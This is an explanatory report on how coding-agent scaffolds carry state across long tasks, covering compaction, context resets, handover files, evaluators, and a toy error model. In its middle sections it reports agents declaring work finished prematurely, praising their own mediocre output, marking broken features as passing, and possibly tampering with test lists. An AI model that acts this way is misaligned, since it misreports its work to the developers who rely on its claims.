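# Persistent and single-session agent scaffolds on long engineering tasks: the evidence and how to test it fairly

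## What is an agent scaffold, and what can persist during a long task?

An AI coding agent consists of a language model, which reads and writes text, and the software around it, which opens files, runs commands and ends the run. Developers call this software a scaffold or a harness. During a task of many hours, the agent will sooner or later fill the model's input, stop early, crash or restart, and the scaffold then determines what the agent still has to work with. Some scaffolds keep the whole conversation, some keep only the files on disk, and some keep nothing. A persistent scaffold carries at least some state past such a break. The choice of scaffold matters more as tasks get longer. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes a run of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that lasted about 25 hours and produced some 30,000 lines of code.

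### The model, the loop and the context window

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) provides the example used throughout. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent receives a working program and its user documentation, but no source code or internet access. It must write new source code, and a script that compiles it, so that the result behaves like the original. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per task, then compare the two programs' behavior. One of the originals is delta, a command-line tool that displays the differences between two versions of a file. Suppose an agent has ten hours to rebuild it.

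The model is a function from one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to another. It has no memory between calls, so any information the agent has about delta's options in hour six must come from its training or from the text the scaffold sends it then. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how most current agents assemble that text. The scaffold starts with standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and the task. The model answers with a tool call, such as a request to run delta with its help option. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the history and sends everything to the model again. This loop continues until the model replies without a tool call, and the scaffold then hands control back to the user. The natural stop, where an agent declares its task finished, is mechanically just such a reply. A session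 is one such conversation between scaffold and model, from an empty history to its end.

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The limit for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is 1,000,000 tokens. Choi's 25-hour run used about 13 million, though that total may count the same text many times, since each call sends the history again. A long run can still outgrow the window. The quality of a model's reasoning also tends to fall well before the limit, an effect researchers call context rot. Scaffolds respond with compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter version.

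Agents have enough disk space to store the full transcript, and many do, but summarizing it afresh for every query would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that turning an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary with Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. Deployed agents therefore carry the compacted version forward, so the model may never again see a detail that the summary omits, even if it is still on disk.

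The terminology is not settled. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) treats "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms. Where it separates the two, the scaffold is the structural code and the harness is the finished product that contains it. These systems range from roughly 100 lines of code for mini-SWE-agent, a research baseline, to about 1.1 million for Codex. An evaluation harness is a different kind of program, which wraps a whole agent to run it against tests. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the model's abilities, the infrastructure that the harness supplies, and the code that the agent creates for its own use as it works. For example, a script that the agent writes to compare its version of delta with the original is part of neither the model nor the scaffold. It is stored with the task's files and persists only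 if those files are kept.

### Five kinds of state

By hour five, the agent has built up several things that a scaffold can keep or discard separately. The most obvious is the conversation, which contains the outputs the model has seen, the ideas it tried and dropped, and its reasons. If the scaffold discards the conversation, the agent loses any finding it didn't write down elsewhere, such as an odd interaction between two of delta's options, and must run the experiment again. In the simplest designs, the conversation is lost when the process ends. Ark, the research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), keeps its history only in main memory, so every run starts with an empty history. Saving that history to disk would allow Ark to resume an interrupted task.

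The workspace is the set of files the agent works on, such as source code, build scripts and tests, and losing it means losing the product. The conversation and workspace usually match, but a scaffold can restore one without the other. Pi, a small open-source agent in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, stores its conversation as a tree and lets the user return to an earlier branch without changing the files. The conversation given to the model may then predate a function that is already on disk. OpenCode, another open-source agent, also takes snapshots of the files and can revert them along with the conversation.

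Notes are text that the agent or the scaffold writes for later sessions, such as a list of finished features or a file of open bugs. They are short and contain only what seemed worth recording at the time. Without them, a new session has to infer the plan from the code. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) borrows Anthropic's comparison of this situation to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives knowing nothing about the previous shift. Notes are easy to overlook as a separate kind of state because they often sit in the same directory as the code, but an experimenter can delete them and leave the code.

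A scaffold may also keep a record of past attempts and their scores. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of thirteen open-source agents. One of them, Moatless Tools, arranges its attempts in a tree. Each node holds a snapshot of the files, a count of visits and a reward between -100 and +100, so the search can return to a promising earlier version. An agent without such a record can't easily tell whether its current program is better than the one it had three hours ago, and it may repeat an approach that has already failed. The record need not include the conversations from earlier attempts. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), which also uses ProgramBench, a new worker agent receives selected reports from earlier workers and access to the shared workspace. For delta, the official tests are hidden, so any score in the record depends on the quality of the agent's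 own checks.

Running processes are the easiest kind of state to forget. A shell has a current directory and environment variables, and it may be halfway through a build. *BOXBOX* (2026) documents a case in which the shell exited while an agent was waiting for a long compilation, and the scaffold raised an error before its recovery routine could run. The repaired version opens a new shell but deliberately does not repeat any command that may or may not have finished, so the agent has to inspect the files to work out what was completed. *Quine* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which agents can clear their conversation while the operating-system process keeps its identity, open files and position in the input stream. mini-SWE-agent starts a new subshell for every command, so even a change of directory does not carry over to the next one.

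*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also counts permissions, credentials and outside commitments, such as a half-completed purchase, as persistent state. An agent rebuilding delta without a network connection accumulates little state of this kind, but one with the right to deploy software would accumulate more.

### Four kinds of run

Experiments on long tasks combine these kinds of state in four main ways, which lead to quite different situations near the end of the ten-hour delta job.

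| Kind of run | What ends it | The agent's situation late in hour ten |
|---|---|---|
| One session to its natural stop | The agent declares the task finished | It stopped long ago, and its files await scoring |
| Continued session | The time budget | It has all its code and one long conversation, compacted where necessary |
| Chain of fresh sessions, cleared every three hours | The time budget | It has all its code and perhaps notes, with a conversation less than an hour old |
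| Restarts from scratch | The time budget | It is on a new attempt and has no access to the earlier ones |

The first row describes ordinary use. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran single agents this way on sixteen hard ProgramBench tasks, including delta. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 32 minutes on average, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol after 67. Both would leave most of a ten-hour budget unused. Stopping is poor evidence that the work is complete, because in all 17 GPT-5.6 Sol runs that the researchers read by hand, the agent quit right after one of its own checks had passed.

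In a continued session, the scaffold prompts the agent to keep working when it tries to stop. Each time this happened, Lyu and colleagues replied with the number of minutes remaining, told the agent that the workspace was not final, and asked it to keep comparing its program with the original on new inputs. Codex's automatic compaction kept the conversation within the context window. The agent is therefore still in the same session at hour ten, but a few lines of summary may have replaced much of what it read in the first hour.

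A chain of fresh sessions clears the conversation at intervals but keeps the workspace, sometimes with notes. Lyu and colleagues cleared the conversation every three hours and kept both code and notes. Their chains started from code that a continued session had already worked on for 8 to 12 hours. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the interval is one hour, and the agent receives a message to update its memory files five minutes before each reset. A chain can also reset after each attempt at a task instead of at fixed times. In the "Ralph loop" that Osmani describes, a short shell script picks the next unfinished item from a task list, starts the agent with an empty conversation, runs the tests, adds a line to a progress file and begins again.

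An agent restarted from scratch inherits no conversation, workspace or notes, so it can't build on earlier attempts or inherit their mistakes. At 32 minutes each, eighteen complete attempts at delta would fit one after another in ten hours. Something outside the attempts then has to choose among the results. According to Rombaut's survey, Agentless generates 20 candidate patches independently by default and takes a majority vote. SWE-agent has a retry mode in which a reviewing model picks the best of several full attempts. Such a scaffold does keep a record of past attempts, but doesn't show it to the agent working on a new one.

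### Why "persistent versus single-session" is ambiguous

The four kinds of run don't divide into persistent and single-session agents, though people often frame the choice that way. A continued session is both single and persistent. A chain of fresh sessions uses many sessions and discards each conversation but keeps all the work.

The research literature uses "persistent" and "single-session" inconsistently. *ProgramGym* (2026) applies "single-session" to a workflow that stays in one conversation and loses early evidence to compression. Its alternative uses isolated sessions for analysis, implementation and review, connected by handoff documents, a shared workspace and saved revisions that are known to compile. In that comparison, the single session has the weaker memory. In the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, the single continued session retains more, because the chain of sessions has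 the same files but not the old conversation. The two papers therefore test different kinds of persistence.

Software products use the word "session" differently, so the label alone doesn't distinguish a continued session from a chain of separate ones. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, closes its session at every compaction and opens a child session linked to the old one, as Barbaste and colleagues found in its code. Someone counting sessions in its database would mistake one continued session for a chain. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, according to Osmani, a "session" is a log of every thought, tool call and observation, stored apart from both the scaffold's process and the machine that runs the commands. If the process crashes, a new one can rebuild its state from the log.

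Ding and colleagues distinguish persistent agents from episodic ones by whether durable state outlasts the task and shapes later behaviour. By that test, even a 25-hour run is episodic if it leaves nothing behind for the next job. Calling a scaffold persistent is therefore not very informative without specifying which state persists and what break it survives.

### What existing agents keep

Real products differ a great deal in what they carry from one session to the next. Rombaut read the source code of the thirteen agents at fixed versions and recorded this, among other things, for each one.

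| What carries over between sessions | Agents |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the agent has learned | SWE-agent, OpenHands, AutoCodeRover, mini-SWE-agent, DARS-Agent |
| Intermediate outputs, so that an interrupted pipeline can resume | Agentless |
| Settings written by the user, and a cache of code analysis | Aider |
| Rules or memories that the model writes to a file | Cline, Gemini CLI |
| The full session, with messages and tool outputs | OpenCode |
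| Memories that a background process extracts from past sessions | Codex CLI |
| Several databases, including a graph of the code | Prometheus |

Four of the five agents in the first row exist mainly to run benchmarks, where each task is supposed to be independent, so their lack of memory is unsurprising. Nearly all the agents for everyday interactive use keep some information. The categories overlap. For example, Codex is listed under extracted memories, but it also stores its transcripts and can resume a session from them.

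Scaffolds differ just as much in how they handle history within a session. OpenHands keeps an unalterable log of events and computes from it what the model will see. Aider replaces old messages with a summary. mini-SWE-agent does no compaction and crashes when the history exceeds the context window, so it cannot continue a session past that point without changes. Yang and colleagues chose it for their ProgramBench results because a simpler scaffold has less influence on a comparison of models.

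The survey has a single author. It doesn't measure performance, so it can show what an agent stores but not whether storing it helps. It also describes the systems at one point in time, and they change quickly. When Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven systems in July 2026, they found that OpenHands now instructs the model to save lasting facts in AGENTS.md, a file that later sessions read. Gemini CLI had dropped its special tool for saving memories, and its model now edits the memory files directly.

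Even an exact version number doesn't identify the kind of run. Lyu and colleagues used Codex 0.154 at the same reasoning level for both their continued sessions and their chains of fresh sessions, but they cleared the conversation every three hours in the chains. Their natural-stop runs are harder to compare with these two because they used an older version, 0.147, at a higher reasoning level, and lacked the instruction about a fixed time budget that the continued sessions received before the task.

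## How do persistent scaffolds carry work across sessions?

A scaffold can keep a long job going by shortening the conversation so that the same session continues, or by ending the session and saving enough information to disk for a new one to take over. Many systems do both.

### Shortening the conversation

The mildest technique is to delete old tool outputs by rule. In its first hour on delta, an agent might print the documentation, dozens of test results and several source files, and it will rarely need the exact text again. According to Anthropic's documentation, its API can clear such outputs once the conversation passes a length the developer sets. Each call stays in the history, as Anthropic's developer cookbook explains, so the agent can repeat a command if it needs the output again. The method is therefore safest for outputs the agent can reproduce.

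Clearing requires no summary, but it loses some of the savings from prompt caching. Providers cache the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) puts the price of cached tokens at 10% of the normal input price. Deleting text invalidates the cache from that point on, so Anthropic recommends removing a large amount at once.

Compaction also replaces the model's own messages with a summary. It happens on request or when the conversation reaches a token threshold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details. The scaffold then adds the five files the agent opened most recently. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* advises developers to start with a summarizing prompt that captures everything relevant and only then trim it, since a detail may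 turn out to matter hours later.

An agent can do worse with a poor summary of its history than with the full history. Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026), in *Pack Light, CarryOn*, tested several methods with Claude Opus 4.7 on 40 long computer-use tasks, such as editing presentations and lab reports. The agent earned 50.3% of the available credit with no compression, 44.9% with generic summaries and 37.4% with a sliding window, which keeps only recent history. Their own system reached 55.9%. It refers the agent to the documents and application states that already contain the finished work, and keeps goals, constraints and open problems as text. Forty tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions from the smaller gaps. The uncompressed agent's whole history also still fit in the context window, which it wouldn't on a much longer job.

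The timing of compaction and the choice of what to compress also matter. In most products, the scaffold controls both. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) compared this with giving the model control. In the standard arm, the scaffold summarized the history when it filled 80% of the token budget, but left the initial instructions and the ten latest events intact. In the other arm, the model could replace any stretch of history with its own summary and retrieve the originals from an archive.

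Giving GPT-6.1 Sol control over its own context raised its score on 90 document-research questions from 21% to 56% with a budget of 32,000 tokens. The effect was much smaller on 22 machine-learning engineering tasks and appeared only at the tightest budgets, probably because those tasks needed less context. Claude Opus 5.5 edited its context in only 4% of tasks, and at small budgets it did worse than in the standard arm. GPT-6.1 Sol went back to the archive after 19% of its compactions, so even a model that summarizes well regularly leaves out information it later looks up.

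An archive makes compaction reversible. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, the session log that Osmani describes serves as the archive, and the scaffold can fetch any part of it after the text has left the context window. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the reason for this design is that nobody can know in advance which tokens later turns will need.

### Starting again from files

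Anthropic's engineers call the break between two sessions in a chain a context reset. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, contrasts this with compaction. A reset gives the new session a fresh context, but the handover files must contain enough for it to continue.

Models don't always write good notes. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote summaries to disk without being prompted. The model sometimes paraphrased its task and left out important details, and it occasionally used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. Performance fell when Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own memory system. When Anthropic gave the same model a folder for notes on BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 67.2%. The two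 findings are compatible because Anthropic added the folder, whereas Cognition used the notes to replace an existing memory system that worked.

Later models seem to take better notes. Anthropic had several Claude models play Pokémon with a memory folder. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges. Opus 4.6 is also a stronger player, so the example doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

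### Anthropic's scaffold of November 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a scaffold that combines a reset with several kinds of handover file. Its example task is to build a clone of claude.ai. Given only a one-line request, the agent failed in two ways. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway, leaving a half-finished, undocumented feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, the agent in a new session would see that much of the application existed and declare the job finished. Compaction didn't prevent this, partly because the summaries didn't always include clear instructions.

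Anthropic's remedy begins with a special session that prepares the project for all the others.

| What the first session writes | How later sessions use it |
|---|---|
| A list of more than 200 features, each with test steps and a pass or fail mark | To choose the next feature and see how much remains |
| A progress file | To learn what earlier sessions did |
| A startup script | To launch the application without working out how |
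| A first commit in git, the version-control system | To review earlier changes and undo bad ones |

Every feature starts marked as failing. The prompt instructs later sessions to change only that mark and strongly warns against deleting or rewriting tests. Anthropic stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than Markdown, but the format doesn't prevent tampering. For delta, one entry might require long lines to wrap as they do in the original, then list the commands for comparing the two programs.

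Anthropic calls the first session the initializer agent and the others coding agents, but they differ only in their opening prompt. The system prompt, tools and scaffold are the same. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, set out the coding session as a fixed procedure. Together, the two accounts give roughly this program:

```
run the initializer session      # writes the list, notes, script and first commit

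while any feature is marked as failing:
    start a session with an empty conversation
    read the progress file, git log and feature list
    run the startup script and test the basic functions
    repair anything that is broken
    choose the most important failing feature
    implement it and test it in a browser
    if it works:
        mark it as passing and commit the code
    add a summary to the progress file
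```

Limiting each session to one feature is meant to curb the agent's habit of attempting too much. The list is meant to keep the agent from declaring the work finished too early, since an agent that starts a session and sees 140 failing entries has little reason to think the work is complete. The agent runs the basic test before any new work because a previous session may have left the application broken. For the claude.ai clone, it started the server, opened a new chat, sent a message and checked that a reply arrived.

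Each commit is a checkpoint, so the agent can return to the last working version if a change goes wrong. In the next session, the agent can read the commit messages as a history of the project. Anthropic also asked the agent to end each session with code that a developer could merge into the main branch, with no major bugs and adequate documentation.

Claude also needed explicit instructions about testing. Without them, it would run unit tests or send requests to the server, then mark a feature as complete even though it failed for a user. Results improved greatly when Anthropic told the agent to operate the application through a browser. The agent still couldn't see some things, such as the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that used those boxes tended to have more bugs.

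The outer loop is ordinary code and can be very simple. *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, a software package that implements this two-prompt design, waits three seconds after each session before starting the next. A session usually lasts 5 to 15 minutes, and building all 200 features takes many hours. A user can interrupt the program and resume it later with the same command, because the program finds the feature list on disk and skips the initializer.

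Anthropic justifies each part of its scaffold by citing a failure that its engineers had observed. Its account includes no success rates and no runs with individual parts removed, so it is better evidence that the failures occur than that each remedy is necessary.

### Deciding when the work is done

In the November scaffold, the agent itself marks features as passing. After a careless test, it can mark a broken feature as passing, and in every later session the agent will see the mark and skip that feature. An external check reduces this risk.

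Claude Code lets developers attach a script, called a stop hook, that runs whenever the agent tries to finish. If the script's check fails, the agent has to continue. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code lets the agent stop anyway after the hook has blocked it eight times in a row. Users can also set a goal in words, and a separate evaluator checks after every turn whether the agent has met it.

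The name "Ralph" refers to both a chain of fresh sessions and a single continued session. The original Ralph loop, as Osmani describes it, starts each item on a task list with an empty conversation. Prabaker and Wilson point out that Claude Code's official Ralph plugin instead uses a stop hook to keep one session going, with compaction, until the agent declares the work complete or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

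A script can only check what its author knows how to test. Some scaffolds therefore use a second agent, with its own conversation and instructions, to evaluate qualities such as usability. Rajasekaran found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, and that it was much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make the builder self-critical. The evaluator still needed several rounds of tuning, because early versions found real bugs but then judged them minor and approved the work. Prabaker's team tried showing the evaluator the builder's full record but preferred a short, structured handover, because the evaluator could adopt the builder's mistaken confidence.

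### The planner, generator and evaluator

Rajasekaran built these ideas into a scaffold that Anthropic published in March 2026. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then writes the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and an evaluator exchange files until they agree on what the feature must do and how to test it. After the sprint, the evaluator clicks through the running application and grades it against several criteria. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed list of faults.

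Rajasekaran compared this system with a single agent by asking each to build a tool for making retro video games, with a level editor, a sprite editor and a mode for playing the games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5.

| Version | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | The editors looked plausible, but the game ignored all input |
| Full scaffold | 6 hours | $200 | The game was playable, with faulty physics and a wall that blocked the level |

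The full version was clearly better in this run. Its planner had expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, including sound, animation and an AI-assisted level designer, spread over ten sprints. The agreed tests included 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator also tried to play the game, which the single agent apparently had not done properly.

The comparison is a weak experiment, though. It covers one run of each version on one request, and the person who built the scaffold judged the results, with no hidden tests and no blinding. Another $9 run might have produced a working game. The full version also had a larger specification, a guide to visual design, work in stages, agreed tests, a carefully tuned evaluator, 18 times as much time and 22 times as much money. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent about 22 times and kept the best result, or told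 it to continue testing and improving one application for six hours. Without runs like these, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the scaffold's structure and how much came from doing more work.

The comparison is even weaker evidence on whether a chain of fresh sessions beats a continued one, because Rajasekaran had dropped context resets by this point and the agents in the full version worked in one continuous session with automatic compaction. It does show that the full scaffold could produce a playable game from one sentence, and that an agent can hand over an application whose central function doesn't work. Prabaker presented the system as an expensive experiment and did not recommend it as a default way to build software.

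Rajasekaran next tried to simplify the scaffold. A drastically reduced version performed worse than the original, and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time, which is a better method, though he still judged the effects by inspecting the results. When Opus 4.6 came out, he dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. He kept the planner because the generator attempted a less ambitious application without it.

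Anthropic reports that the revised scaffold built a browser-based music studio in about four hours for $124, and that the generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours without sprints. The evaluator still found serious gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button captured no sound. The lower cost doesn't show how much the revision saved, because the model and the task had also changed.

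### Context anxiety

Anthropic originally added context resets partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to hurry or stop early when it seemed to be near the end of its context window, a behavior developers call context anxiety. Cognition reported in September 2025 that the model took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room, and that it consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, often giving very precise wrong figures. Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It also found that the model behaved as though it had ample space when Cognition enabled a window of one million tokens but used no more than 200,000 of them.

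Compaction was not enough for Anthropic's long builds with Sonnet 4.5. It shortened the history, but the agent continued in the same conversation and its "context anxiety" could persist. Resetting worked because it removed the conversation entirely, but it made the scaffold more complicated, used extra tokens and added some delay whenever a new session had to catch up.

When Anthropic ran the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer wrapped up work prematurely. *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes that the resets "had become dead weight." The timing is uncertain, because Prabaker said that Opus 4.5 also showed the anxiety and that it disappeared with Opus 4.6. None of these accounts gives a rate for the behavior before and after, so the claim rests on the engineers' observations of their own runs.

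*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar under controlled conditions by giving six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. All the problems fitted well within the models' token limits. A panel of language models searched the reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete. It found them in 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's. Models overestimated the tokens required by about 24% in attempts with signs of anxiety and underestimated them by 19% in the others.

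The researchers asked for these estimates after each attempt, so the figures can't prove that a wrong estimate made a model give up. Sonnet 4.5 needed resets in Anthropic's long builds but seldom gave up on a long puzzle, which suggests that the behavior depends on the setting as well as the model. Training also affects the behavior, which fell by more than half when Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned a model on successful solutions without anxious statements. A change of that size between two commercial releases is therefore plausible.

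Each workaround in a scaffold rests on an assumption about what the model can't do, and a new model can make that assumption false. Developers used resets because they expected the agent to rush as its context filled up, and sprints because they expected it to lose coherence on a large build. They used the long feature list because they thought the agent needed detailed direction, but Wilson noted that the list could also force later sessions to carry out an early design mistake. Keeping an outdated workaround can do harm. Resets, for example, use time and tokens, and they discard findings that a better model could have used.

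An assumption can also become true again with a newer model. Devoto and colleagues gave models a budget of 64,000 tokens and warned them when their context was nearly full. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their history and carried on, while Claude Opus 5.5 usually wrapped up and gave its answer. Some of those answers may have been ready, so this is not clear proof that the warning made it stop early. Still, a developer can't infer from Opus 4.5 that Opus 5.5 will keep working up to the limit, and would have to run the newer model with and without resets to find out.

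## Why would keeping state help, and when would it hurt?

Persistence saves an agent from redoing finished work, but it also preserves mistakes. A toy model illustrates this tradeoff with invented numbers and doesn't describe any real agent.

### A model with twenty stages

We can divide rebuilding delta into N stages, such as parsing the options, wrapping long lines and coloring the output. We assume that the agent does each stage correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and for now that it notices every fault immediately.

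Suppose first that any fault sends the agent back to stage one with an empty workspace. To finish, it needs N correct stages in a row. Let E(k) be the expected number of stage attempts before it has k in a row. The agent needs E(k-1) attempts to reach k-1, then one more, and with probability 1 - p it has to start over. So E(k) = E(k-1) + 1 + (1 - p)E(k), which simplifies to E(k) = (E(k-1) + 1) / p. Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

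E(N) = (1 - p^N) / ((1 - p) p^N).

If the scaffold instead keeps finished stages, the agent repeats only the one that failed. Each stage takes 1/p attempts on average, so the whole job takes N/p. With 20 stages and p = 0.9, restarting takes about 72 stage attempts and keeping finished work takes about 22. With 40 stages, the figures are about 667 and 44. But if a better model raises p to 0.99, the 20-stage job takes about 22 attempts with restarts and 20 without. Persistence therefore saves the most work on long jobs where the agent often fails a stage.

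Real agents miss some of their faults. Suppose the agent detects a fault with probability d and otherwise accepts the broken stage and moves on. On each attempt, it accepts a correct stage with probability p and a broken one with probability (1 - p)(1 - d). An accepted stage is therefore correct with probability p / (p + (1 - p)(1 - d)). For 20 stages and p = 0.9, the results are:

| Chance of detecting a fault (d) | Finished runs with all 20 stages correct | Stage attempts, restarting after each detected fault | Stage attempts, keeping accepted stages |
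|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 72 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 54 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 36 | 21 |
| 0 | 12% | 20 | 20 |

Both scaffolds have the same success rates because both build only on stages that passed the agent's own check. Keeping state reduces the number of attempts, but this reduction shrinks from 50 attempts to none as the agent gets worse at detecting its own errors.

Keeping state can even hurt when the only check comes at the end. Suppose d = 0, and a grader reports whether the finished program is correct but not where it fails. An agent that starts again after each rejection needs about eight complete attempts on average, or 165 stage attempts, to succeed. An agent that keeps its files can't tell which of its 20 stages is wrong.

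### How well agents detect and repair their faults

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran an experiment that closely resembles this model. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 coding requests. Their scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, opened a fresh conversation for each request but kept the repository. A grader ran hidden tests after every request but never showed the agent the results.

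The failure rate stayed at 3–6% per request. With p = 0.95 and d = 0, the stage model predicts that 36% of chains will pass without a fault, and the observed average across ten models was 39%. The final repository passed every test in 51% of attempts, a higher share because agents sometimes repaired earlier damage.

However, the stages were not independent. A request failed about twice as often when the repository already contained a fault. Project difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because agents given the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the broken code than on the developers' correct code. When agent-written code had passed the hidden tests, agents built on it almost as successfully as on human code. A scaffold that keeps the workspace can therefore lower p for later stages, so an undetected fault does more harm than it does in the model.

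Cuadron and Gupta then added some of the missing detection by telling the agent after each failed request that verification had failed and giving it one chance to repair the code. Completion rose from 51% to 59%, although more chains had a test that broke at some point. The gain was modest because agents that received only this message fixed just a tenth to a third of their faults. If the stage model allows one repair attempt with a one-in-five chance of working, perfect detection raises success from 36% to 44% at p = 0.95, a similar gain on a stricter measure of success.

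*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents working on command-line tasks tried to verify 99.5% of their complete solutions, but when a check correctly exposed an error, they repaired it only 49% of the time. Detection depends on the type of fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%. An agent rebuilding delta would probably notice a crash more often than a slightly wrong line break.

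Keeping the conversation doesn't seem to make agents notice their earlier errors. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), each agent extended one software feature over 2 to 10 stages in a single persistent session and workspace. After a failed stage, the agent left the error unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed. It passed the next stage 22.6% of the time after a failure and 70.2% after a success. Some of that gap must come from features that are difficult at every stage, but 72.9% of the later stages that failed had inherited defects.

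### Two limits

Persistence adds nothing if the whole task fits in one session and the agent can fix its own mistakes within it, because no later session needs the saved state. More tasks meet these conditions as models become more capable or context windows grow.

At the opposite extreme, the agent's first design cannot work and the agent has no way to find out. For example, it might build delta to process one line at a time, although some of the highlighting requires comparing neighboring lines, and its own tests might never cover such a case. If this happens with probability 0.6, a run that keeps the first design can succeed at most 40% of the time. Three independent attempts include at least one sound design with probability 1 - 0.6^3, or about 78%. Reaching that success rate requires something outside the attempts to pick the right one, because choosing at random brings the rate back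 to 40%. Each attempt also gets only a third of the time budget.

The 78% figure also assumes that attempts fail independently, and the evidence is against that. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compiles published results for an agent called USEagent, which solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt. Five independent attempts would solve 86.7%, but five fresh attempts solved 49.5%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), repeated runs by the same AI on the same software task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. A model that treats runs as independent given the task's length predicts about 60%. Much of this agreement is probably because some tasks are easy or impossible for a particular agent. If the 60% chance of a dead end means that 60% of tasks defeat the agent whichever design it starts with, three attempts still succeed only 40% of the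 time.

An agent could save effort by abandoning a failing attempt early, but such attempts are hard to identify early. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) analyzed 147,002 records of coding attempts and found that the opening steps were almost useless for predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. Predictors could separate hard tasks from easy ones, but an agent can't decide whether to restart a task from its difficulty alone.

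A scaffold can instead restart on a fixed schedule, such as the Luby schedule, which runs attempts of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. For any unknown distribution of running times, its expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the expected time under the best fixed cutoff. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applied the schedule to a language model searching for control rules, and in one short run an early idea beat what longer refinement had achieved elsewhere. The guarantee assumes that the scaffold can recognize a success and that attempts are independent, so the schedule doesn't remove either of the problems above.

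### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the cost of keeping history. Suppose each of the 20 stages adds one unit of text and the scaffold sends the whole conversation once per stage. The agent then reads 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 units. If the scaffold clears the conversation after every stage, the agent reads 20 units plus the text it needs to catch up in each new session. Clearing is cheaper if catching up takes less than 9.5 units per session. But if repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, as with Anthropic's prompt caching, the break-even point falls to just under one unit. A long conversation can therefore be cheaper than a series of new sessions that each reread the code.

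Compaction reduces the reading, but its losses accumulate. If each of 20 summaries had a 2% chance of permanently dropping an essential requirement, only 67% of runs would keep all their essential requirements. Files can prevent some of these losses, since a failing test preserves a requirement even when the summary omits it. Keeping the conversation may also anchor the agent on its early ideas, so it refines a poor design when it should look for another.

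The conversation also contains the agent's errors, and these can cause further errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running sum over many turns and then altered the record of their earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did on later turns. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with the small model Qwen3-8B. The researchers resumed unfinished runs from the same state with the same number of actions left, but inserted one to three failed actions into the history. Success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, but the failed actions lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more. The effect is real but small, and it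 may be even smaller in current reasoning models.

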